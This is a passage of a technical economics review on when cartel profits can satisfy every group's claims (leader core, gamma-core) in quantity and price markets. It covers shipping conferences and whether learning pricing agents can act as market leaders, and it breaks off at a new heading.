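Currarini and Marini asserted in 2001 that non-linear costs are enough to empty the leader core. In the 2013 report version of their survey, Currarini and Marini give an example as Proposition 6. The price is a minus total output, and a firm that produces y pays y²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. They print a full-cartel profit of

a²n²/(2n + 1)²

and a lone-leader profit of

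a²(a² + 5n − 1)/((n + 1)(n + 5)²),

and conclude that a lone leader always earns more than an equal share. The version that appeared in *The Manchester School* in 2014 has the same two formulas.

These formulas are wrong. If a doubles and every firm doubles its output, the price doubles and all revenues and costs quadruple. Every worth must therefore be proportional to a², but the printed lone-leader profit is not. The conclusion does not follow from the formulas either. With two firms and a = 1, they give a lone leader 0.068, which is less than the 0.080 each firm would get from an equal split of the printed cartel profit.

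In the full cartel, each firm should produce a/(2n + 1), and the joint profit is

na²/(2(2n + 1)).

The printed figure is what results from subtracting a cost of y² for each firm instead of y²/2.

A follower's best response in this market is to sell half the price. With n − 1 followers and a leader that produces L, the price is 2(a − L)/(n + 1). The leader's profit is 2L(a − L)/(n + 1) − L²/2, which is highest at L = 2a/(n + 5), where it equals

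2a²/((n + 1)(n + 5)).

An equal share of the cartel profit is a²/(2(2n + 1)). This is larger than the lone leader's profit if (n + 1)(n + 5) is greater than 4(2n + 1), which simplifies to (n − 1)² > 0 and so holds for any market with at least two firms. With two firms and a = 1, a lone leader earns 0.095 and an equal share is 0.100.

Larger groups have no reason to leave either. If s firms lead together, they earn 2sa²/((n − s + 2)(n + 3s + 2)), which is less than s equal shares for every group smaller than the full cartel. The equal split is therefore in the leader core, as are a range of other divisions, so Proposition 6 is incorrect for the example it uses. The same holds for any cost of the form ky²/2 with k > 0. The full cartel can keep each firm's marginal cost low by spreading output over all the firms, but a lone leader that expands bears its rising costs alone.

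### When followers have more than one best response

A fixed cost, which is a different kind of non-linear cost, does empty the core. Suppose there are two firms, the price is again 1 minus total output, and a firm pays a fixed cost of 1/64 if it produces anything. If the leader commits to 3/4, the follower's best positive output is 1/8, which it sells at a price of 1/8. Its revenue of 1/64 just covers the fixed cost, so it makes zero profit whether it produces or stays out. The leader earns 11/64 if the follower stays out and 5/64 if it produces.

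Currarini and Marini's leader core requires a single predictable response from the outsiders. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) extends it to cases where the outsiders could settle on more than one equilibrium, by using the one that is best for the breakaway group. In the fixed-cost market, each firm can then claim 11/64 by leading alone. The full cartel needs only one firm to produce and earns 15/64, which is less than the two claims' total of 22/64, so the core is empty.

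Selecting the equilibrium that is best for the leader is optimistic and generally makes an empty core more likely. Here it makes almost no difference, because a leader could produce slightly more than 3/4 and be sure of keeping the follower out. The core is empty because a leader can drive its rival out of the market. If both firms chose at the same time, each would earn about 0.095 after the fixed cost, which is less than 0.117, half the cartel profit.

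Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that the generalised core is non-empty only for a narrow class of games, which they call separable. In these games, each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. Quantity competition is not separable, because a firm's revenue is its own output multiplied by a price that depends on everyone's output. The theorem also requires an equilibrium that gives the players the highest possible total payoff, and in such a market a cartel would have nothing to gain.

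One of their examples of an empty core can be read as a market with two firms, although they present it only as an abstract game. Firm 1's price is 1 − q₁ − 2q₂, and firm 2's is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂. If one firm leads and produces 1/2, the other does best to produce nothing, and the leader earns 1/4. This is also the firms' highest possible joint profit. Either firm could earn all of it by leading, so no way of dividing it satisfies both. Such a market would be unusual, since an extra unit from the rival lowers a firm's price twice as much as an extra unit of its own.

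The example also contradicts a lemma that Chakrabarti and colleagues repeat from earlier work, that the leader core is non-empty if the followers' response is always unique. In their example the response is unique, but the leader core is empty. The four-firm market with a unit cost of 12 is another counterexample. The rest of the lemma, that the leader core lies inside the gamma-core, still holds.

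The first premise is therefore not true of quantity markets in general. A breakaway group's ability to lead does not by itself show that the cartel's profit is too small to meet the claims on it. Applying the premise to a particular cartel also requires evidence about the shape of demand, the firms' costs and how the remaining firms would respond to a departure.

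## The core when firms compete on price

Most pricing agents set prices rather than quantities, which changes what a firm gains by moving first. A quantity leader can count on its rivals to cut output when it expands, but a firm that commits to a low price cannot count on its rivals to raise theirs. It can induce them to charge more only by charging more itself, and then they can undercut it.

### A two-firm example

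Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 1 − (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price). Firm 1 earns p₁(1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂), and its best response is p₁ = 0.5 + 0.25p₂. In the one-period equilibrium, each firm charges 2/3 and earns 4/9. In a cartel, each charges 1 and earns 1/2.

If firm 1 leads, it knows firm 2 will charge 0.5 + 0.25p₁, so it expects to sell 1.25 − 0.875p₁. Its best price is 5/7, and firm 2 responds by charging 19/28.

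| Situation | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cartel | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Firm 1 cheats, firm 2 does not respond | 0.750 | 1 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| One-period equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Firm 1 leads, firm 2 follows | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |

The profits in the first three rows are exactly four times those in the two-firm quantity market. The temptation to cheat is therefore proportionally the same, and the critical discount factor is again 9/17. Only the last row differs. Multiplied by four, the quantity leader's profit would be 0.500 and its follower's 0.250. Leading adds 12.5% to a firm's equilibrium profit in the quantity market but only 0.4% in the price market.

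The leader core contains every division of the cartel's profit of 1 that gives each firm at least 0.446. The gamma-core requires 0.444, so the ability to lead rules out few additional divisions. The cartel also remains stable when the goods are closer or more distant substitutes. If the substitution parameter is g instead of 0.5, a leader earns (2 + g)²/(8(2 − g²)) and an equal share of the cartel profit is 1/(4(1 − g)), which is larger for every g between 0 and 1.

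Whether a price cut is profitable depends on how soon the rival responds. A firm that charges 0.75 earns 0.563 while its partner stays at 1. Once the partner switches to its best response of 0.688, the firm earns only 0.445, less than its cartel share. If the partner only matched the cut, the firm would earn 0.469, which is also less than its cartel share. If the partner reacts by returning permanently to the equilibrium price, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 gains from cheating only if the reaction takes at least seven periods.

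### Why it can be better to follow

In the example, when firm 1 leads, both firms earn more than in the one-period equilibrium, but the follower gains more, which economists call a second-mover advantage. The leader has to raise its price to get the follower to raise its own, and the follower sells more by pricing slightly below the leader.

Firms with very different costs can be an exception. Amir and Stepanova, in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, show that a firm with a large enough cost advantage over its rival does better by moving first. In the market above, the advantage has to be extreme. With its own costs still at zero, firm 1 prefers leading to following only when firm 2's unit cost is above about 1.21, almost twice the original equilibrium price. At a unit cost of 1.43, firm 2 can no longer sell anything at a profit.

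Even then, the core of a two-firm market is not empty. The cartel could always charge the prices that result when firm 1 leads, so it earns at least firm 1's profit as leader plus firm 2's profit as follower. If firm 2 would rather follow than lead, that total covers what each firm could earn by leading. The core can therefore be empty only if both firms prefer to lead. This would require each firm's price as leader to be below its best response to the other's price as leader. When prices are strategic complements and there is a single equilibrium, both prices would then be below their equilibrium levels. But no leader would choose such a price, because its rival would cut its own price in response.

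Amir and Stepanova also let the firms choose when to move. With linear demand, they use a criterion that favours the safer equilibrium when firms are unsure what their rival will do, and predict that the low-cost firm will go first. A laboratory experiment, *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019), partly supports this. Low-cost firms set their price first more often than high-cost firms did, but the most common outcome was that both waited.

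### A theorem for any number of firms

Currarini and Marini prove that the leader core is non-empty for any number of firms if their actions are strategic complements and three other conditions hold:

- The firms are identical.
- A higher price at one firm always helps the others, or always harms them.
- Each firm's profit is strictly concave in its own price, so successive increases of the same size add less and less profit, or take away more and more.

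They also assume that profits change smoothly with prices and that there is a single one-period equilibrium.

The proof compares the leaders with the outsiders. In a price market, leaders charge at least as much as outsiders. If a leader charged less than some outsider, it could raise its profit by charging more. The other leaders would also benefit, and the outsiders would respond by raising their prices, which would help the leaders further.

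An outsider therefore earns at least as much as a leader, because it could copy a leader's price and would then face rivals whose prices were no lower than those the leader faces. Suppose that a group could leave and earn more than its equal share of the cartel profit. Each outsider would earn at least as much as the average leader, so all the firms together would earn more than the full cartel. This is impossible, because the cartel could have charged the same prices.

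The argument works in quantity markets if all firms choose at the same time, but not for quantity leaders, who earn more than their followers. With simultaneous choices, members of a breakaway group restrict their output to protect each other's revenue. Outsiders benefit from the higher price without restricting output as much, so they earn at least as much as the members. Stamatopoulos uses the argument for games in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and the total of all actions.

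Stamatopoulos shows that, under a further condition, which quantity markets meet, the outsiders need not all separate to deter a group from leaving. In a ten-player game, a group of three has no reason to leave if it expects the other seven players to form at least five groups.

### Where the theorem stops

Currarini and Marini's proof does not apply to three or more unequal firms, because an outsider that copied a leader's price would not necessarily earn the same profit. Stamatopoulos (2018), in *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games*, proves that the gamma-core is non-empty for unequal players. The proof assumes strategic substitutes, meaning that a player gains less from increasing its action when the total of all actions is higher, so it covers many quantity markets but not ordinary price competition.

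When goods are nearly identical, a firm can lose all its customers over a small price gap, and beyond that point its profit no longer changes smoothly with prices. This difficulty matters little for the conclusion if the outsiders act separately, since they would undercut any leader that charged much more than cost.

When capacity is limited, prices may no longer be strategic complements. Suppose two sellers of the same good have no costs, each can supply at most 1/2, total demand is 1 minus the price, and the customers who value the good most buy first. If one seller charges more than 1/8, the other does best to undercut it slightly. If the first charges less than 1/8, the other earns more by raising its price to 1/4 and selling to the remaining customers. The theorem does not cover this market, but its conclusion still holds, because a leader can earn at most 1/16, half its equal share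 of the cartel profit.

The market used in most experiments with pricing agents also violates the assumptions. A seller's profit there is not concave, because it levels off towards zero when the price is far too high instead of falling ever faster. But the leader's profit can be calculated directly. In Lee's four-firm version, a lone leader facing three separate outsiders would earn about 0.08, hardly more than in the one-period equilibrium and less than its cartel share of 0.20. Groups of two and three would earn about 0.09 and 0.12 per member, respectively, by leading. The equal split is therefore well inside the leader core, even though a firm can earn 0.34 by undercutting rivals that do not respond.

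### Price and quantity competition in the same market

Lardon (2019), in *Convexity of Bertrand oligopoly TU-games with differentiated products*, studies a market in which a firm with price p sells

V − p − r(p − average price).

V sets the level of demand, and r measures how readily customers switch to cheaper sellers. All firms have the same constant unit cost. Lardon proves that the game is convex under the gamma assumption, which means that a firm adds more to a group than to any smaller group within it. Convexity is a stronger property than having a non-empty core, and it gives firms an incentive to form large groups.

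In Lardon's three-firm example, V = 5, the unit cost is 1 and r = 2. The full cartel earns 12. If all firms set prices at the same time, a single firm that leaves earns 3.36 and a pair that leaves earns 7.05, so the gamma-core contains the divisions of the 12 that give each firm between 3.36 and 4.95. If the firms that leave set their prices first, they earn only slightly more, 3.37 for a single firm and 7.08 for a pair, and the range shrinks to between 3.37 and 4.92.

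Lardon (2017), in *On the Coalitional Stability of Monopoly Power in Differentiated Bertrand and Cournot*, compares this with quantity competition between the same firms. The full cartel earns the same profit either way, but a breakaway group usually earns less when firms compete on price. In the three-firm example, a firm that leaves alone would earn 3.36 under price competition and 3.67 under quantity competition. With up to 25 firms, the price gamma-core contains every division of the profit that is in the quantity gamma-core, as well as others.

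With more than 25 firms, neither core necessarily contains the other. Large breakaway groups can then earn more under price competition than under quantity competition, because when firms set quantities, many outsiders expand their output as the group restricts its own. In a 50-firm example with r = 28, a group of 41 earns 305.4 by leaving if firms set prices and 302.4 if they set quantities.

The 2017 paper also gives the worths of all groups for three firms with unequal costs. If V = 1, r = 2 and the costs are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the cartel earns 0.540. The claims of the three pairs are the hardest to meet, and meeting them all takes a total of 0.484 under gamma, or 0.485 if each pair can lead. So both cores are non-empty in this case too, although the general theorem does not cover it.

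For identical goods, Lardon finds that every division of the cartel profit that gives no firm a loss is in the core, because any group that leaves earns nothing. But Lardon cites a 1978 model by Mamoru Kaneko in which the core is empty when there are more than two firms. In Kaneko's model, some of the firms can leave together with customers and trade among themselves.

### Outsiders that keep their prices high

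Most results in favour of the cartel assume that the outsiders split up, which is harder to defend in price markets than in quantity markets. Lardon draws on work by Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson, who showed in 1985 that any group of firms in this market gains by setting prices together. When the group raises its prices, its rivals raise theirs too. Price-setting outsiders have a reason to keep cooperating after a firm leaves, whereas quantity-setting outsiders often do better apart.

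A firm that leaves alone can then undercut a group that keeps its prices high. Lardon shows that the delta-core is empty when there are at least five firms for r = 2, seven for r = 10 and thirteen for r = 50.

The effect of leadership can be separated from the effect of what the outsiders do. With the same V, cost and r as in the three-firm example but five firms, an equal share of the cartel profit is 4. A lone leaver would earn the following:

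| Timing | Outsiders split up | Outsiders stay together |
|---|---|---|
| All choose at the same time | 3.210 | 4.156 |
| The leaver sets its price first | 3.213 | 4.165 |

Moving first adds less than 0.01 in either column. When the outsiders stay together, the core is empty even if no firm can lead. Their cooperation is also plausible here. If all firms choose at the same time, each of the four outsiders earns 3.63 if they stay together and 3.21 if they all separate.

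Lardon reports that Huang and Sjöström's recursive core, which assumes that the firms outside a coalition settle on a stable arrangement of their own, is also empty in this kind of market when there are more than ten firms. So a large price cartel may well be unable to satisfy all its members, because a firm that leaves benefits from the restraint of those that stay.

Lee's four-firm market is too small for this to happen. If one firm left while the other three kept cooperating, it would earn about 0.16, or 0.18 if it could set its price first, compared with its cartel share of 0.20. An agent could gain by leaving this cartel only if its rivals responded slowly or less sharply than their own interests require. The worths used to calculate the core exclude both possibilities because they assume that the outsiders have already chosen their best responses.

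## What an empty core says about whether a cartel breaks down

The core only compares the cartel's profit with the claims that groups of firms have on it. It does not show when a group would leave or what the market would look like afterwards. An empty core is therefore not a forecast that the cartel will break down and prices will fall, although the third premise treats it as one.

### Claims that cannot all come true

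In the four-firm market where A, B and C produce at no cost and D has a unit cost of 12, the cartel earns 2,500, while the firms' claims as lone leaders add up to 2,521. A, B and C each claim 784, which one of them would earn by committing to 56 units while the other three firms respond with 30 units between them. Each claim is calculated as if the firm making it were the only leader. If two or more of the low-cost firms produced 56 units each, the price would be zero, because customers take only 100 units even when the good is free. If A alone led, the four firms would earn 1,180 in total, less than half the cartel's profit.

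The cartel is still not safe, because one departure is enough to end it. Suppose the cartel pays D 169 and the others 777 each. A would gain 7 by leading alone, but would earn nothing if B also committed to 56 units at the same time, so leaving is worthwhile only if A puts the chance of this below 0.9%. If A and B both led and each allowed for the other, each would produce about 37 units and earn 465, far less than 777.

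The claims also assume that a group that leaves the cartel can act before the remaining firms. Currarini and Marini study a game in which firms announce which group they want to join and whether they will act early or late. With identical firms and strategic substitutes, the full cartel is stable if it acts early, because a group that leaves can then no longer lead. With strategic complements, it is stable if it acts late, because followers do better than leaders. In the four-firm example, if firms that left had to choose at the same time as the rest, the firms' claims would total only 1,613 and the core would not be empty.

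### The size of the shortfall

The claims in this example exceed the cartel's profit by 21, or less than 1%. The epsilon-core, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in the 1960s, allows for such gaps. It contains the divisions of the profit that give every group at least its worth minus a fixed amount ε, which can represent the cost of leaving.

Spread over four firms, a shortfall of 21 requires a leaving cost ε of 5.25 per firm. The cartel can then pay A, B and C 778.75 each and D 163.75, and no firm gains by leaving. Larger groups have no reason to leave either. For example, A and B together would receive 1,557.50 in the cartel but only 1,045 by leading as a pair. The leaving cost is 0.7% of what A expects to earn as a leader. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.9, a one-time cost of 52.5 is enough to deter leaving.

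The gap is much larger in the market with three identical firms if the outsiders stay together as one follower. The lone-leader claims then add up to 0.375, while the cartel earns 0.25. To keep the firms in the cartel, leaving would have to cost each of them about 0.042 per period, a third of what a leader earns.

Some cartels have imposed such costs by contract. *Competition and Cooperation in Liner Shipping* (Sjostrom, 2009) describes how members of shipping conferences, which are formal agreements between shipping lines on a route, posted bonds from which the conference deducted fines. *The Most Reasonable Solution for an Asymmetric Three-firm Oligopoly* (Zhao, 2013) notes that merger contracts usually let members break up the deal if they pay a penalty.

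Zhao's model also includes the cost of forming a group, which has the opposite effect because it reduces the profit that members can share. When D's unit cost is 5 instead of 12, the four-firm cartel earns only 33 more than the firms' total claims, so running costs of 1.3% of its profit would empty the core. With a margin this small, a minor change in the assumptions can determine whether the core is empty.

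### Breaking up and merging again

Even after a group leaves, the cartel may form again. *Cartel Formation in Cournot Competition with Asymmetric Costs* (Abe, 2021) studies markets in which one firm has a cost advantage and all groups choose their quantities at the same time. When some firms leave a group, its remaining members stay together.

In one of Abe's examples, a full cartel of four firms earns 25/64. The low-cost firm could earn 16/64 by leaving alone, and each of the other three could earn 4/64 by doing the same. These amounts add up to 28/64, more than the cartel earns, so the core is empty. But if the low-cost firm leaves, it and the other three earn only 20/64 in total, so both sides can gain by merging again. None of the other ways of grouping the firms is stable either, and Abe shows that a series of profitable mergers leads from each of them back to the full cartel.

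Abe calls the formation of the full cartel "transient" in such cases. How long the market spends in each state depends on how quickly firms leave and negotiate, which the model does not include. Zhao likewise suggests that when no arrangement is stable, firms merge and break up in an endless cycle. Average prices in such a market could be close to the cartel level or well below it.

### Partial cartels

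Alternatively, a smaller cartel may replace the full one. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) defines a cartel as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In its model, the cartel sets the price, and the outsiders accept it and choose their most profitable output at that price. The cartel therefore moves first, whereas in a leader-style deviation the deviating firm does.

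A stable cartel always exists when the number of identical firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm and adds outsiders one at a time as long as the next would gain by joining. The process ends when no outsider would gain by joining or every firm is a member. No member would then gain by leaving, because the firms are identical and the last one to join gained by doing so.

A stable cartel can be very weak. In their example, the quantity sold per firm is 1 − p, where p is the price, and a firm that produces q has costs of q²/2. The only stable cartel has three members, however many other firms there are. With ten firms in the market, it raises the price from 0.500 to 0.512, while a cartel of all ten would raise it to 0.667. Members earn 0.128 each and outsiders 0.131. A member that left would earn slightly less than 0.128, because the price would fall.

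Small cartels do even worse if the outsiders choose their quantities at the same time as the cartel. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out that some mergers reduce the joint profit of the merging firms. Suppose three of five identical firms merge in the market where price equals 1 minus total output. Their joint profit falls from 3/36 to 1/16 because the two outsiders expand as the merged firms cut back. If four merge, their joint profit stays at 1/9.

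In general, a cartel of k out of n firms is profitable only if k is at least

(2n + 3 − √(4n + 5))/2.

Economists often summarise this as an 80% rule, but 80% is the minimum, and the required share rises towards 100% in large markets.

Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, derives which cartel would form if firms could commit to staying out. The firms take turns in a fixed order. The first proposes a group, which forms if all its members accept, and a firm that refuses makes the next proposal. A group cannot change once formed, and its members share their profit equally. In a Cournot market, the first firms stay alone until just enough are left to form the smallest profitable cartel, and those remaining firms form it.

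| Number of firms | Cartel that forms | Price with this cartel | One-period equilibrium price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 92 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

High prices can persist even when the core is empty. The delta-core is empty in both the three-firm and ten-firm markets, yet Bloch's game produces the full cartel with three firms. With ten firms, the full cartel does not form, but the price is still nearly four times its equilibrium level.

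Bloch's firms cannot leave a group they have joined, but the nine-firm cartel can also survive without this rule. Each member earns 0.0123, while the outsider earns 0.111. If a second firm left and the other eight stayed together, the firm that left would earn 0.0625. But the eight would split up, because each would earn 0.0083 apart and only 0.0078 together. A member that foresees this expects to earn 0.0083 by leaving, so it stays. But if it could leave and set its quantity before the others, it would earn at least 0.025.

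A different bargaining procedure can change the outcome. Porteiro, Pérez-Castrillo and Macho-Stadler report in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements* that firms in a Cournot market that make a series of two-party agreements always end up in the full cartel, provided that there are enough of them at the start and they are patient enough. In Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra's approach, groups can only split, and those that split take later splits into account. Currarini and Marini report that the full cartel is then stable with three, four or five firms, unstable with six, seven or eight, and stable again with nine. It is stable when the partial cartels that might follow a departure would also break up, because the firm that left would then have no cartel to benefit from.

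The firms could also form two rival cartels. d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986), in *On the Stability of Collusion*, find that no firm wants to switch cartels if the two are equal in size or differ by one member. With ten firms in two cartels of five, the price is 1/3, as in Bloch's game. But this arrangement lasts only if every firm must belong to one of the cartels. Each member earns 1/45, and would earn 1/16 by leaving to act alone if both cartels carried on without it.

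### Contracts and payments between firms

The core also rests on two assumptions about cooperating firms, one of which is that they can make binding agreements. A firm then either keeps to the cartel's plan or leaves openly, so the core does not account for secret cheating. In the two-firm quantity market, cheating is profitable even though the equal split is in the core, so a cartel with no means of enforcement can break down even when the core is non-empty.

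Breakaway groups of two or more firms need binding agreements too. If firms cannot make them, only the claims of single firms count. The core of the four-firm market would still be empty, because the four firms' claims as lone leaders add up to more than the cartel's profit.

Zhao considers a game cooperative if its players can take joint actions, such as negotiating and enforcing an agreement. By this standard, independent pricing agents that observe only each other's prices are not playing a cooperative game, although shared pricing software might act as a coordinator.

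The other assumption is that firms can pay one another. In the four-firm market, the cartel pays D to stay idle. When D's unit cost is 5, the payment must be at least 400, because D could earn that much as a lone leader.

Without payments, D would have to earn the 400 from its own sales. At the cartel price of 50, it makes 45 on each unit, so it would need to sell about 9 units. Producing them would cost 44, which is more than the 33 by which the cartel's profit exceeds the claims, so the core becomes empty. It stays empty if the price changes slightly or if D serves the whole market in some periods, and it is also empty when D's unit cost is 8. A small cost disadvantage therefore makes this cartel more stable only if the firms can pay each other.

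Identical firms with constant costs do not have this problem, because they can share the profit equally by producing equal amounts. Shipping conferences solved it openly by allocating sailings and sometimes pooling revenue. An illegal cartel would have to hide such payments or find a substitute for them.

### Threats instead of contracts

In a repeated market, whether the core is empty does not settle whether the threat of punishment can replace a contract. With three identical firms and outsiders that stay together, the core is empty, but firms that are patient enough can still sustain the full cartel by threatening to return to the one-period equilibrium forever. Two very impatient firms may fail to sustain a cartel even when the core is non-empty.

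The two accounts differ in how the other firms react to a departure. In the leader core, outsiders give their best one-period response, even though this makes leaving more attractive. In a repeated game, they can accept a lower profit for a time if this deters the departure or brings the leaver back.

When the shortfall is small, very little retaliation is enough to remove the gain from deviating. If the other firms in the four-firm market answered A's 56 units with 30.125 units instead of 30, A would earn 777, the same as in the cartel.

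The three-firm market requires a stronger reaction. When A leads with 1/2, the best joint response for B and C is to sell 1/4. If they sell 1/3 instead, A earns only its cartel share of 1/12. This punishment costs B and C 11% of their joint profit in each period, but if it persuaded A to return to the cartel, they would then earn three times as much as they do while punishing. The threat cannot deter a firm that has irrevocably committed to its quantity, unless the firm foresaw the punishment before committing.

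### An empty core as a reason to form a cartel

Economists have used empty cores to explain why cartels exist in ocean shipping. They argue that competition between shipping lines may have no stable outcome, and that the lines make agreements to create one. Lester Telser helped develop the underlying theory and surveyed this kind of work in 1994. Pirrong (1992) applied the theory to the industry in *An Application of Core Theory to the Analysis of Ocean Shipping Markets*.

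Sjostrom illustrates the problem with three people who each want a taxi to the airport. A taxi holds two passengers and costs £5 however many it carries, and each person is willing to pay up to £10 for the trip. The three do best by taking two taxis, which gives them a total benefit of £20 after fares. But any two can share a taxi and have £15 between them. Giving every pair at least £15 would require a total of at least £22.50, so the core is empty. If A and B share a taxi and pay £2.50 each, C has to pay £5 to travel alone, and can offer A a seat for £1 instead. A and C are then both better off, but B now has to pay £5 and has the same reason to make a new offer.

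Shipping has a similar problem. A shipping line can avoid much of the cost of a voyage by not sailing, but once a ship sails, its unused space is lost. Because capacity comes in whole ships, there may be no price at which supply matches demand. A conference of lines can end the constant rebidding by fixing prices and allocating sailings.

Sjostrom (1989) used data from shipping conferences to compare this explanation with an ordinary cartel model, and concluded that the evidence supported the empty core. But some later evidence fits the cartel model better. Sjostrom's 2009 survey cites an estimate by Deltas, Sicotte and Tomczak that passenger shipping cartels reduced westward migration across the Atlantic by 20–25% in the first decade of the twentieth century. A cartel that only stabilised the market would not need to restrict travel that much. A 1998 US law took away much of the conferences'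 control over their members, and the European Union ended their exemption from competition law in 2008.

The game in this research includes customers as players, whereas the cartel games above include only the sellers and represent customers by a demand curve. Two taxi passengers can secure their £15 whatever the third person does, but whether a leader gets 784 depends on how its rivals respond. In the shipping game, competition itself is unstable, and the cartel is a proposed remedy.

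This reason for forming a cartel does not arise in the standard experimental market for pricing agents, where each extra unit costs the same to produce and sellers have no capacity limits. If all sellers sold at cost, no group of buyers and sellers could do better by trading among themselves.

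## Whether a learning agent can act as a leader

The claims that can empty the leader core come from firms that choose first. To lead in this sense, a firm must stick to its choice and foresee how its rivals will respond, and the rivals must see that choice and respond in their own best interest. According to the second premise, a pricing agent that departs from the cartel price is such a leader because its rivals see the new price and react to it, but this does not establish the other conditions.

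### Commitment and the speed of updating

In the two-firm quantity market, a leader that produces 1/2 would earn more by producing 3/8 once its follower has responded with 1/4. An agent that keeps choosing the most profitable output given its rival's current output will therefore cut back, and the follower will then expand. If they take turns adjusting, the lead soon disappears.

| Step | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit |
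|---|---|---|---|
| Leader commits, follower responds | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Leader adjusts | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.141 |
| Follower adjusts | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.117 |
| Leader adjusts | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.118 |
| Follower adjusts | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.113 |
| After many steps | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the leader updates. Suppose the follower always plays its best response, while the leader moves only part of the way towards its own best response each period. The amount by which the leader's output exceeds 1/3 then halves in about nine periods if it moves 10% of the way each time, and in 92 periods if it moves 1%. An agent that never updates keeps its lead for as long as its rival keeps responding. An agent can therefore become the leader simply because it learns slowly or because its owner has switched its learning off.

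A Q-learner stops updating its estimates when training ends, but this does not commit it to a price. Its table contains a response to every combination of recent prices, so its price can change whenever a rival's does. A language-model agent reads the latest prices and chooses its price again each period. Either kind of agent may hold a price steady for a long time, but nothing in its design requires it to.

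### Learning to lead without a model of the rival

A slow agent earns a leader's profit only if it has chosen the right output. The textbook leader calculates that output from its follower's best responses. A learning agent can find it by trial and error if it waits long enough before judging each trial.

Suppose both agents produce 1/3 and one of them tries 0.4. Its profit falls from 0.111 to 0.107 while its rival stays at 1/3, so an agent that compares profits after a single period will return to 1/3. Once the rival has cut its output to 0.3, however, producing 0.4 earns the agent 0.120. An agent that holds each output until the rival has adjusted, and compares only the profits after that, will eventually settle on 1/2.

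An agent has much less to gain from leading in price markets. In the earlier two-firm example with differentiated goods, a firm that leads raises its price from 0.667 to 0.714. Its profit dips from 0.444 to 0.442 until the rival responds, and then rises to 0.446. If demand varies at random, an agent could easily miss such a small gain.

The follower does not need to know that it has a leader either. An agent that tracks only its own profits can still adapt to a rival that keeps its output fixed. The fixed output also gives a Q-learner the stable environment it needs to find the best policy, but the leader cannot count on the follower's best response until the long training is over.

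### Followers that respond too little or too much

A follower that does not play its best response changes what a leader can earn. Suppose the follower in the quantity market starts at 1/3 and cuts its output by k for every unit that the leader adds. The leader's highest profit is then

(2 − k)²/(36(1 − k)).

If the follower plays its best response (k = 1/2), the leader earns 0.125. If it responds half as strongly (k = 1/4), the leader earns at most 0.113. If it responds slightly too strongly (k = 0.6), the leader earns 0.136.

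Since 0.125 is exactly the leader's cartel share, the cartel is more stable if followers cut their output too little in response to the leader, and the core is empty if they cut it too much. A follower that matches the leader's output (k = −1) also gives the leader 0.125, but only if the leader produces the cartel output of 1/4, so an agent that learns to lead such a follower learns to cooperate.

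### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

A seller's pricing technology may commit it to a price. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model two sellers, one of which can change its price only at the start of each period, while the other can also change its price during the period. The slower seller is the leader because it cannot change its price again when the faster one responds.

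In their example, neither seller has costs, and each sells 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price). If the sellers set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn 1. If the fast seller can respond instantly, the slow one charges 1.50 and earns 1.125, and the fast one charges 1.25 and earns 1.563. Prices and profits rise less if half of the period's sales take place before the fast seller can respond. The slow seller then charges 1.20 and earns 1.08, and the fast one charges 1.10 and earns 1.21.

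The cartel price in this market is also 1.50, and each seller would earn 1.50 at that price. A slow seller that leads therefore charges the cartel price, and the fast seller undercuts it. The fast seller earns 4% more than its cartel share, while the slow seller earns 25% less, so a firm can gain by leaving this cartel only if it follows. If each seller could count on following, they could together claim 3.125, which is more than the cartel's profit of 3. If each expected to lead, they could together claim only 2.25.

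Both sellers prefer different speeds to equal ones, because with equal speeds, slow or fast, they choose at the same time and earn 1 each. In the example with profits of 1.08 and 1.21, a fast seller with an equally fast rival would pay up to 8% of its profit to become slower. A firm may therefore choose to stay slow, even though its rival gains more.

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They do not identify which retailer is which, but they report that two could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more price changes for that product over the next three days than they otherwise would have. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than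 the fastest retailer for identical products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

This pattern fits the model, in which the slow firm charges more and the fast firm undercuts it. But the data on price changes show only that the fast retailers react, not that they play their best response. The slow retailers may also charge more because their customers are less sensitive to price. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs explain little of the price gap, but they acknowledge that differences in demand could contribute. They fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and estimated that differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on the model being correct, because there was no period of simultaneous pricing to compare with.

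Leadership raises prices in this model because prices are strategic complements. When firms compete on quantity, leadership lowers the price, from 1/3 to 1/4 in the two-firm market.

### Committing to a rule

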